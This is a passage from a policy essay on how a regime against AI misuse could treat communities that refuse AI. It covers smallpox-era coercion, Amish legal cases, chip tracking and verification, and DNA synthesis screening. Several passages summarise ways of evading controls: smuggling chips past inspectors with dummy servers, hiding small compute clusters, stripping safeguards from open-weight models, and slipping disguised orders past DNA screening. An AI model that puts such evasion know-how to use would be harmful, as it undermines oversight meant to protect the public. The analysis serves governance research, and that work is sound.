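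A community might fairly object that such an exemption rewards it for staying as it is. If villagers wanted a clinic with a modern laboratory, they would have to accept inspectors too, and outsiders would then be enforcing what began as a free choice about technology. Inspectors would visit every other clinic as well, so the village would be losing a privilege rather than being punished, though it will not feel that way to the villagers.

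### Four communities

The people of North Sentinel Island have the best claim to a complete exemption on their own land. Infobae's *Los pueblos más aislados del mundo* (2026) gives an estimate of 50 to 150 inhabitants, and nothing suggests they have any dangerous equipment. Inspecting them would also be far more dangerous than leaving them alone. According to the campaign group Survival International, the population of the Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, fell by as much as 99% after outsiders brought diseases.

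India already does roughly what a conditional exemption would require. It bans boats within five kilometres of the tribe's island and follows a policy that officials call "eyes on, hands off", according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*. Some people still get past the ban. An American landed in 2025, and police arrested two fishermen in the surrounding waters the following February. But the American stayed for only five minutes, and a laboratory would need months of deliveries, so patrols that miss some visitors could still catch someone building one.

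The main threats to the islands' isolated peoples come from outside, including illegal fishing and large development projects, according to Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026). If a trigger is met, the authorities should therefore remove the intruders, preferably at sea, and leave the residents' exemption in place. Any observation must also be from a distance, because the islanders have shot arrows at both helicopters and boats, which one specialist reads as a clear refusal of interference.

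An Old Order Amish settlement whose farms lie among those of outsiders could safely be spared surveillance of its members and any permanent enforcement presence, provided that the exemption covered only named households. The shops and couriers serving the district would still be subject to the general rules, and they could report an order for unusual laboratory equipment without anyone entering an Amish home.

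This arrangement has two weak points. An Amish farmer might rent a barn to a stranger without asking what it was for, so the regime would have to check any building rented to an outsider. And if the neighbours wore Bostrom's freedom tags, the tags' cameras would film the Amish at markets and on roadsides. The regime would have to delete or blur those recordings, or the Amish would still be under surveillance even though they wore no tags. Even then, someone would have to keep a list of the exempt households, and some communities might object to that too.

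A state that refuses AI but has universities and stored chips is a very different case, even if its people are just as sincere. Suppose it banned AI after a ministry had bought 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, and locked them in a warehouse. If connected and run, the chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The state would therefore have to declare them and allow inspections. Because a yearly visit would not be enough, the warehouse would also need seals and sensors that raise an alarm when someone moves a chip.

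The state could also sell or destroy the chips. It would then need much longer to build a forbidden model, so it could reasonably ask for lighter checks. Its universities would be harder to give up, and their biology departments may matter more for misuse than the chips do, because a student with a foreign laptop and access to a good laboratory has most of what he needs. Inspectors would have to visit those laboratories, but this would not justify cameras in the homes of people who never enter a laboratory. The state also would not need foreign police on its soil if its own police could respond in time.

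The last case is a commune that forbids AI, welcomes newcomers and runs a biology laboratory, perhaps to breed hardier crops. It has the weakest claim to an exemption, even though it may have refused AI more thoroughly than anyone else. Bostrom's five semi-skilled people could join and work there for a year, using the laboratory's equipment. The ban on AI would hardly slow them down, since they could consult a model before joining and bring the instructions on paper.

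The commune's laboratory would have to meet the same requirements as any other, including inspections, a record of what comes in and goes out, and some check on newcomers before they could work there. The commune's kitchens and bedrooms could remain private as long as inspectors could account for the dangerous materials. If the members found this intolerable, they could close the laboratory, which would put them in much the same position as the Amish. Refusing newcomers would help less, because any existing member who changed his mind about the world could still use the laboratory.

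## How earlier universal programmes treated people who refused

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Eradication required stopping the virus in every country, including among people who did not want the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in January 1967, when smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year, and aimed to finish in ten years. The last natural outbreak came on 26 October 1977, about ten months after its target.

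WHO's official history of the campaign, in *Lessons and Benefits*, records that the organization could not compel a member state to keep its promises, so its staff had to persuade reluctant governments, sometimes by going directly to heads of state. Villagers had less protection than governments, because once their state had agreed to the campaign, vaccinators might bring the police to their door.

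### Smallpox in South Asia

India first tried to vaccinate everybody against smallpox. Health workers reached about 80% of the population, but the country still had some 80,000 cases in 1967, almost as many as in 1963, according to The India Forum's *Can India Beat Corona the Way It Beat Smallpox?* (2020). As Barrett's condition for eradication implies, high average coverage did not help places where many people were unprotected.

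The programme then changed its method. Teams carried a photograph of a patient covered in pustules, searched for cases, and paid 100 rupees to anyone who reported one. They isolated each infected household and vaccinated the people around it.

When the aim was to vaccinate everybody, every person who refused counted as a failure. Under containment, the teams could leave a refuser alone if there was no smallpox nearby, but they put far more pressure on one who lived next door to a case. By the end of 1974 they were cordoning off every household or village where they found the disease. In Nepal, guards stood at the doors of infected people to keep them in and unvaccinated visitors out. As cases became rarer, the Indian teams vaccinated a wider ring of people around each one and raised the reward to 1,000 rupees, so a refuser near one of the last cases probably faced more pressure than any earlier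 refuser.

Nepali Times retells an incident from Bihar, in northern India, that the historian Paul Greenough described in his work on the campaign's last phase. One midnight in 1975, health officials and police broke down the door of a tribal family's house, held the family down and vaccinated them. The householder, Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho people, told the team afterwards that resisting them had been his religious duty, and that being overpowered by so many strangers was no sin.

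American doctors working for WHO were among those behind such methods, and they also intimidated local health officials. One American health worker later admitted to breaking down doors and vaccinating crying women, and recalled being "awful in my conviction of purity of purpose". Greenough concludes that coercion contained outbreaks in the short run. But health workers as well as villagers resented it, and it may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns.

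Nobody knows how often vaccinators used force, because official reports often played down both the force and the resistance. *Considering the “public” in public health* (Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras, 2017) argues that India's smallpox programme stripped people of their human rights through forcible vaccination and quarantine. The medical historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya puts more weight on negotiation. In his account, force was the exception, and officials planned it carefully with politicians and the police because they feared a violent backlash. The teams depended on villagers they hired, who knew where the cases were and what their neighbours would accept. Indian officials also took a larger part in the coercion than a story that blames overbearing Americans would suggest.

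The best example of negotiation comes from Pawapuri, also in Bihar, in April 1975. Smallpox had been spreading there since January, unreported because of a doctors' strike, when Jain pilgrims from all over India arrived for a festival. They refused vaccination on religious grounds. The local police chief, who was feuding with the district magistrate, would not seal off the village. Mahendra Dutta, a central government official, had the police chief overruled and persuaded the pilgrims through their religious head. More than a thousand of them then volunteered to give vaccinations, keep watch or run a community kitchen.

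This account relies on Dutta's memory two decades later. The pilgrims were also not entirely free to choose, because they were inside a cordon that newcomers could enter only if they accepted the vaccine. Still, Dutta did not need to hold anyone down, even though he faced organised religious refusal at a site from which the virus could have reached 150 districts.

Forced vaccination therefore seems to have been quicker rather than necessary. Smallpox usually shows itself within about two and a half weeks of infection, so a refusing household that stayed indoors under guard for three weeks could not have infected its neighbours, and the programme already had guards. The programme also caused some refusals itself. The historian Susan Heydon faults the campaign in Nepal for explaining too little and for offering vaccinations at hours when working people could not come. In India, many people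 distrusted any government health worker because of the state's violent family planning campaign. Bhattacharya told California Healthline that "people's bodies still remember what was done to them."

Speed did matter, though, because the disease killed between a fifth and a third of the people who caught it, and guarding a scattered village for weeks was harder than vaccinating its people in a night. The campaign also probably could not have succeeded without some compulsion, because someone had to keep infected people from travelling, whether or not they agreed.

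### An Amish employer and the social security tax

American courts have decided several times whether the Amish must obey laws that apply to everyone else. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required them to stay longer. The justices thought few other religious groups could make such a case.

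An Amish employer fared worse ten years later. Edwin Lee, a farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, had hired other Amish without paying social security tax for them, because the Amish believe they must look after their own elderly and poor. The tax authorities billed him for more than $27,000. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that paying would violate his faith, but ruled unanimously that he had to pay. The justices reasoned that if he could refuse, a religious opponent of war could withhold the share of his income tax that funds the armed forces, and the tax system could not function. They added that people who choose to go into business cannot use their own conscience to limit the rules that bind everyone else in that business.

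Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people in 1965. The exemption covers members of religious groups that have existed since 1950, oppose such insurance and provide for their own dependants. Anyone who uses it gives up the benefits. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in Lee's case, pointed out that a wider exemption would probably save the system money, since the Amish would collect nothing. He worried about how the courts would deal with other people who might object to a tax on religious grounds. In 1988 Congress gave Amish employers the exemption the Court had refused, if both the employer and the worker belonged to such a group.

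The Court and Congress reached different answers about the same few people because a legislature can write an exemption to fit one kind of community, while a court that grants one on principle has to expect claims from everyone else the principle covers.

### School vaccination in New York

New York wrote a much looser exemption in 1966, which excused children from school vaccination if their parents had sincere religious objections. Shortly before the state repealed it, the share of pupils using it in private and religious schools had risen from 0.54% to 1.53%, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Miller v. McDonald* (2d Cir. 2026). It reached as much as 20% in six Rockland County schools. During the measles outbreak of 2018 and 2019, health officials traced 44 cases to a single child with a religious exemption. The legislature abolished the religious exemption in June 2019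 and kept the medical one. The Amish also lost their exemption, although the outbreak had centred on Orthodox Jewish communities.

Three Amish schools went on admitting unvaccinated children, and in 2022 the state fined them a total of $118,000. It calculated the largest fine, $52,000, by applying the maximum of $2,000 to one day's attendance by each of 26 children. The health department counts every day as a separate violation, so fines for the same children over a 180-day school year could have reached $9.4 million.

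No one used physical force on these children. Their parents could teach them at home, but the families replied that learning in a group is vital to an Amish child's spiritual development, and that the fines would close their schools. One of their lawyers, Siri (2026), argues in *Round Two for Religious Freedom* that the legislators were in effect telling the Amish to get out of New York.

The families also argued that a tiny population in remote places posed far less risk than all the medically exempt children in the state put together. The judges would not compare the groups that way. Nearly all the pupils in an Amish school are unvaccinated, and such clusters were exactly what had worried the legislators. Isolation had not kept measles, whooping cough or polio out of Amish communities. (The court's list also includes tetanus, which people do not catch from one another.)

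This year's measles outbreak in Pennsylvania supports the judges on that point. By early November, the state had recorded more than 1,350 cases and five associated deaths, and the Amish and conservative Mennonites were hit especially hard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (2026). The host of one home wedding had apparently caught the virus at a horse auction, and several relatives of one Amish family fell ill afterwards.

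The families also relied on *Yoder*. The judges answered that the vaccination rule might be a serious burden, but of a different kind, because it did not affect what Amish children learn or believe. That reasoning would be harder to apply to Bostrom's freedom tags, which would record Amish families at home and at worship and bring into the household the kind of technology their children learn to live without. An American court might then apply its strictest test, which a government can still pass if it has an interest of the highest order and no less intrusive way to serve it.

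In December 2025, the Supreme Court set aside a ruling against the families in the New York case and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of a decision that had strengthened parents' religious rights in schools. The appeals court ruled against them again on 30 June 2026. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that the families have asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time. The request was still pending in November, when Physicians for Informed Consent (2026), a group that opposes vaccine mandates, filed a brief in support.

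The justices have turned down emergency requests from other parents, including a Catholic mother in New York in September and a father in Maine on 3 December. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted both. These orders do not settle the Amish case, which may have the best chance of success, according to CIDRAP News' *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines*. One law professor quoted in the article would not be surprised if the Court made states restore religious exemptions.

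Pennsylvania still allows religious exemptions and has tried persuasion. State health workers have held more than 290 temporary clinics since May and given 7,500 injections, according to Hindustan Times' *Pennsylvania Races to Stem Measles Outbreak as Amish Wedding Season Draws Crowds*. A clinic in a Chester County firehouse drew only a few dozen people. Then an Amish man called and asked the nurses to come to his home, where they vaccinated more than 100 people in two days. Over 50 households have since invited them in. Persuasion worked partly because low vaccination among the Amish has more to do with habit than doctrine. But the campaign began only after the outbreak was under way, and 7,500 injections is modest for a state with more than 90,000 Amish.

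### Why some exemptions survived

The Amish were a tiny minority in all three American cases and lost two of them, so being few in number helped these refusers less than one might expect. Whether other people could claim the same exemption mattered more. Hardly anyone else could use the exemption the Amish won in *Yoder*. New York's was open to almost any parent, and the Amish lost it largely because of how others had used it.

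The social security exemption has lasted for six decades because it is hard to abuse. Few people will join an Amish church and give up a pension to avoid a tax. An AI regime could also deter abuse by limiting any conditional exemption to communities that existed before a fixed date. That would limit the number of exempt communities, though a determined attacker might still live in one for years to qualify.

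Officials and judges also found it easier to deny an exemption when the person refusing had an alternative. Lee could have worked without employees, and the New York parents could have taught their children at home. Both alternatives were burdensome, but they were better than what the family in Bihar got. An Amish family that cannot accept New York's rule can also move to Pennsylvania. A worldwide regime would remove the option of moving, so it would need to offer alternatives inside the community's own territory.

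A visible danger made New York act after 53 years of tolerance and made the teams in Bihar impatient. But Lee lost over a concern about running the tax system, when there was no emergency. People who refuse AI therefore can't assume that a government will wait for an obvious threat before denying their request.

### How AI misuse differs

Smallpox was unusually easy to find. Its rash was unmistakable, and people without symptoms did not pass it on, so the teams knew which houses to guard and which villages they could leave alone. Someone planning an attack with AI shows no such visible sign, and the first case anyone notices may be the catastrophe itself. The smallpox campaign could also recover from a missed outbreak. When the virus got back into Somalia, for example, the teams returned and stopped it again.

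People had also used the vaccine successfully for more than a century and a half. Vaccination took moments and protected even those who had fought it. Nobody has shown that any monitoring system can stop nearly every attacker, and such a system would have to keep monitoring people for as long as the danger lasted. An abstaining community would benefit only if the system caught an attacker.

Refusing AI is also less dangerous than refusing a vaccine. An unvaccinated child can catch measles and give it to others, which is why New York could argue that clusters of refusers were the problem. Going without AI doesn't make an attack more likely. A regime that monitored people who refuse AI would mostly be guarding against what a stranger might do on their land, and neither the smallpox campaign nor the New York law is a precedent for that.

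The smallpox campaign could also tolerate the resentment it caused, because it was going to end. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980, routine vaccination stopped, and vaccinators did not have to return to Mohan Singh's house. The resentment became a problem for later campaigns against other diseases. A permanent regime against AI misuse would have to keep working among the people it had forced to comply, and it would need some of them to report strangers with laboratory equipment.

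## Monitoring chips and other scarce inputs instead of people

A regime that monitored scarce equipment, rather than everyone who might misuse it, would depend less on the people it had coerced. Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way. They track uranium and plutonium and don't inspect families that own neither.

AI chips could be monitored the way uranium is. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of them, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. North Sentinel Island has no AI chips, and an Amish farm is very unlikely to have any. If controlling chips were enough to prevent catastrophic misuse, inspectors would have almost nothing to check in either place and no reason to watch the residents.

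### Few suppliers

AI chip production has several chokepoints, stages that so few suppliers control that monitoring a few sites covers the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory. Governments that controlled these sites could count every new AI chip and, in the worst case, stop production.

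Chips are much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a set of training data without leaving a trace, but chips have to be physically shipped, and a large cluster of them needs a power supply that outsiders can measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this advantage depends on manufacturing staying concentrated and thinks the time left to use it is shrinking. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the concentration to last for some years.

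### From the factory to the server room

Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now train a model together.

Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. NVIDIA sells some directly, but others pass through server builders and distributors to many small resellers. Tracing every chip along those routes is not feasible, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), and sellers can forge the paperwork. Smugglers have used these gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand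 AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Chips already in use are a separate problem, because nobody recorded where they all went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. They think further work could leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

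Searching from above would not find clusters that small. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Enforcing a limit of 16 chips therefore depends almost entirely on sales records, informers and control of new production.

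Once inspectors know about a chip, they can check remotely that it has not moved far. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. However, someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, and a chip switched off in a warehouse cannot answer at all.

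Developers have built a rough version for the H100, and NVIDIA is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about a hundred-thousandth of what Bostrom's freedom tags would cost at his hypothetical price, although the tags would also catch people who never touch an AI chip. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that existing schemes only report where a chip is and leave someone else to act on the report.

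Checking what a chip is doing is harder. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data centre's owner cooperates, but Ansari found no systematic test of this software against an owner who disguises the work. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result, or limit the data flowing between groups of chips so that the chips can run models for users but can't train a large model together.

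The most convenient tools do not exist yet. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. In his April 2026 survey, Ansari still says this of tamper-proof counters on chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run involved, and remote off-switches. He cites one estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

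| Task | Usable in 2026 | Still unbuilt or unproven | What people without AI chips would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory inspections, production and sales records | A complete registry of owners | Nothing |
| Find existing chips | Ownership records, satellites for sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable detection of small or hidden sites | Perhaps a question about an unusual building |
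| Check location | Visits, video tours, early versions of timed replies | Hardware that a state could not tamper with | Nothing |
| Check use | Cloud companies' records, inspectors on site | Counters on chips, proof of training, off-switches | Nothing |

Human inspectors can replace much of the missing technology if states let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could now place inspectors inside each other's AI companies to read internal logs and question staff. But inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a facility with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local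 law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that would defeat such a performance. Officials would pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy. An owner whose chips were already in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

Every extra check also exposes legitimate secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects this to trap rival powers in a cycle where each side would restrict access for fear of spying, making the other more suspicious and leading it to demand more access. A country with no AI industry has far less to hide from chip inspectors, so it could admit them at little risk.

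### What abstainers would still bear

A regime based on chips would still place some burdens on people who had refused AI, most regularly through import checks. Sixteen H100s normally come in two servers of about 130 kilograms each, which a pickup truck can carry, and smugglers could easily relabel them in a state where no officials look for chips. An abstaining state would therefore have to train some customs officers and share its records, while in an Amish district the seller would do the checking.

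Satellites would also pass overhead, as they already do, which doesn't require the consent of the people below. They could raise false suspicions in countries with industry, though not in villages without mains electricity. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can draw as much steady power as a data centre, so an abstaining state with an aluminium smelter might have to show it to an inspector once or twice.

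How to treat ordinary computers is the least settled question. Koopmanschap and Barten leave home graphics cards and general-purpose processors out of their analysis and say others will have to find out whether these could also be used to break an agreement. MIRI's draft would require permission to import many of them, which is a real loss of independence, though a much smaller one than a camera in every home.

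### How fast the protection erodes

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better methods and better data. If it falls by a factor r each year, a k-fold reduction takes

t = ln k / ln r

years. Scher and colleagues use r = 3. What takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most their draft would normally allow, would then take 10²² after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. At 10²² a developer would not have to tell anybody. A job that now occupies 16 chips would fit on a single chip after 2.5 years.

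By the same arithmetic, projects also become harder to detect. A project that today needs a 10,000-chip site with conspicuous cooling towers would fit into a shipping container after 4.2 years.

The threefold figure comes from models released up to 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several older estimates, including a halving every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but called the method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho also gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

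MIRI has moved away from the figure in its treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated progress at 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on how it averaged the data. Its author expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² | From 16 chips to one |
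|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 18 months | 11 months |
| 50-fold | 14 months | 9 months |

If tenfold is right, the thresholds in MIRI's draft would be out of date before most countries had finished ratifying it.

Progress might be slower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from a few inventions that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers have made their largest training runs about five times bigger every year, so the gains from these inventions have kept growing. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would stop that growth.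 However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³.

Better data is the other likely source of progress, and a freeze on size would limit it less. Developers can train a weaker model on a strong model's output with little computation. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's ability for about 3% of the computation. Existing strong models could still be used this way after a ban. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without new training if it has more computing power while answering.

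Cheaper chips make evasion easier too. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more AI chip performance each year since 2023. If that continued for 4.2 years, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $94,000.

Scher and colleagues recognise that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and write that doing so would be "certainly not morally desirable". They want to restrict research instead, so that the number of operations needed stops falling.

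This is a good arrangement for people who have refused AI. The ban on research would apply to the thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people with the skills to improve AI, few of whom live in abstaining communities, and it would keep inspectors away from everyone else's computers. It could also keep a chip limit effective for much longer. If a ban cut yearly improvement from threefold to 20%, the hundredfold fall would take about 25 years. Without a ban, no chip limit could remain effective against threefold yearly progress for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

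Restricting AI research may not work that well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress. A small group that secretly found a similar improvement could use it before anyone noticed. And if much of the progress comes from better data, the authorities would have to restrict a lot of work that looks like ordinary editing and record-keeping.

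### Models that already exist

Limits on chips work much better for enforcing a ban on AI development than a ban on misuse, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100 chips running at half speed would take about ten years to do that. But the published model has roughly 120 billion parameters, stored mostly in about four bits each, so it takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single H100.

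The largest open-weight models need more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest when it appeared in July 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At four bits each, its parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which a dozen H200s could hold. An H200 has the same speed as an H100 but more memory, so a dozen would count as 12 H100s, under MIRI's limit of 16. A user could also rent the hardware by the hour, or run the model slowly without any AI chips by keeping the parameters in the ordinary memory of a large server.

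Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May that the gap on its general index had averaged four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AISI put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures may understate the gap, since *How far behind are open models?* found that it was eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six on public ones. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source because it reports Epoch AI's data second-hand, says frontier capabilities have tended to reach consumer hardware within about 12 months.

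When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training meaningful help towards biological weapons. If downloadable models lag as far behind in biology as they do in other fields, which nobody has shown, anyone has been able to download a comparable model since about the middle of 2026. Semafor notes that users can remove the safeguards from such models. The danger is already more concrete in computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

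A person doing this in a rented barn would own nothing a chip inspector was looking for. To catch him through his hardware, the authorities would have to search for ordinary computers, including those in people's homes. A ban on publishing the parameters of dangerous models would be much less intrusive, since it would bind only the companies that train them. The ban would have to be in place before the parameters were published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

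### DNA synthesis as a second chokepoint

An attacker who wants to start a pandemic needs materials as well as advice, so a regime could control one of those materials instead of the AI model. DNA is one candidate, and companies make it to order. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. To screen orders, a company compares each one with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

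Screening DNA orders is nearly ideal for abstaining communities. The company does the check, so it never affects a household that doesn't order DNA and would rarely affect a village clinic. It also works the same way whether an attacker got his plan from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

Gene synthesis is a much wider chokepoint than chips, though. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have agreed to screen orders, say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, which leaves about a fifth outside the agreement. Governments have mostly relied on voluntary guidance. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered it revised.

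Screening also misses dangerous orders. In a test cleared with the FBI and published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

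An attacker who can try every company may get an order through even if each one screens accurately. Suppose 38 companies each stop 90% of disguised orders, independently of one another. The chance that at least one ships is 1 − 0.9³⁸, or about 98%. Companies could lower that chance considerably by warning one another whenever they refused a suspicious order, because repeated attempts would then help them catch the attacker.

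Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. Once a machine is installed, no company sees what it makes unless the manufacturer has built in screening. These machines are far cheaper and easier to move than a data centre, and they will probably improve. Screening also does not stop somebody who takes a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory. An abstaining state could help by requiring a licence to import a DNA synthesiser, which would burden few people because hardly anyone there would want one.

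### How long the burden stays low

Chip controls could work against the secret training of a superintelligence for years without troubling people who have no chips. How long they would work depends on how much computation the dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. If danger begins at 10²⁷, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ after 6.3 years if training became three times more efficient each year, or after three years if it became ten times more efficient each year. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could then do the training in about two years. Governments would have to lower the limit towards the capacity of home computers before that point, unless the ban on research had slowed progress. Even if governments started today, the new counters and off-switches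 would take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread, so they could easily arrive too late.

The low burden also depends on how thoroughly governments control everyone else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use protect only to the extent that they cover the world's stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Each year of delay therefore adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find, and abstainers have no influence over that delay.

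Chip controls can no longer prevent the misuse of existing models. For pandemics, DNA synthesis screening could replace much of the surveillance that Bostrom describes, if governments made it compulsory everywhere and benchtop synthesizers did not spread faster than the rules. Cyberattackers can work with a downloaded model and an internet connection, so suppliers have no material to withhold from them. Protection against cyberattacks has to come mainly from the people who write and maintain software, who would need to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them.

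## AI-operated enforcement inside communities that refused AI

Controls on chips and DNA leave gaps. A regime that tried to close those gaps by watching people would need AI to do most of the watching, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, so AI could end up policing people who refused it. Whether that overrides their refusal depends on what the AI does and what their community objected to.

### Five degrees of enforcement

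AI can have five levels of involvement in enforcement, from examining satellite pictures to writing the law. The table matches each level with the kinds of refusal described earlier, using an Amish farm as the example.

| What AI does | Example | Which refusal this overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses images taken from outside | Software compares satellite pictures and finds a new power line | None directly, if a person checks the result before anyone acts on it |
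| Reads sensors inside | A camera in the barn sends video to a model | Refusal to use AI, because the family has to house the equipment |
| Chooses whom humans investigate | A model ranks households by suspicion, and officers visit those at the top | Refusal to be governed by AI |
| Intervenes | A drone blocks the barn door until the police arrive | Refusal to be governed by AI and to depend on it, since the family's safety now rests on the machine's judgement |
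| Decides the rules | A model determines which chemicals farmers may keep | All of these, and the family has no human lawmaker to petition |

No regime design can satisfy people who want to live in a world that AI has not shaped, but AI would keep shaping the world even without a regime.

In practice, it is hard to separate analysing images from choosing suspects. Software that compares pictures of 10,000 farms and picks out three new power lines has largely determined where the inspectors will go. People are still in charge if the inspector can justify his visit without mentioning the software, for example by pointing to a power line that anyone can see from the road. If his only reason is a high score from the software, AI has chosen the suspect. It could do so from shop records, without any sensors on the farm.

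### The idea of an AI guardian

Some writers have imagined an AI that enforces a few prohibitions and otherwise leaves people alone. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called this the "Sysop Scenario", after the system operator who runs a shared computer. A benevolent superintelligence would become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People could do almost anything with what they owned but could not attack or torture anyone.

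His argument resembles Bostrom's later one. If every group had its own superintelligence, one of them would eventually be an aggressor, just as someone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. If every group instead had perfect defences, a tyrant could torture people behind them and nobody could intervene.

Yudkowsky also thought the Earth might become a refuge for people who preferred twentieth-century technology, and he insisted that they would still have rights. But even this earliest version of the guardian did not exempt abstainers, because he expected the Sysop to be present on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", partly to stop anyone from attacking the other refugees.

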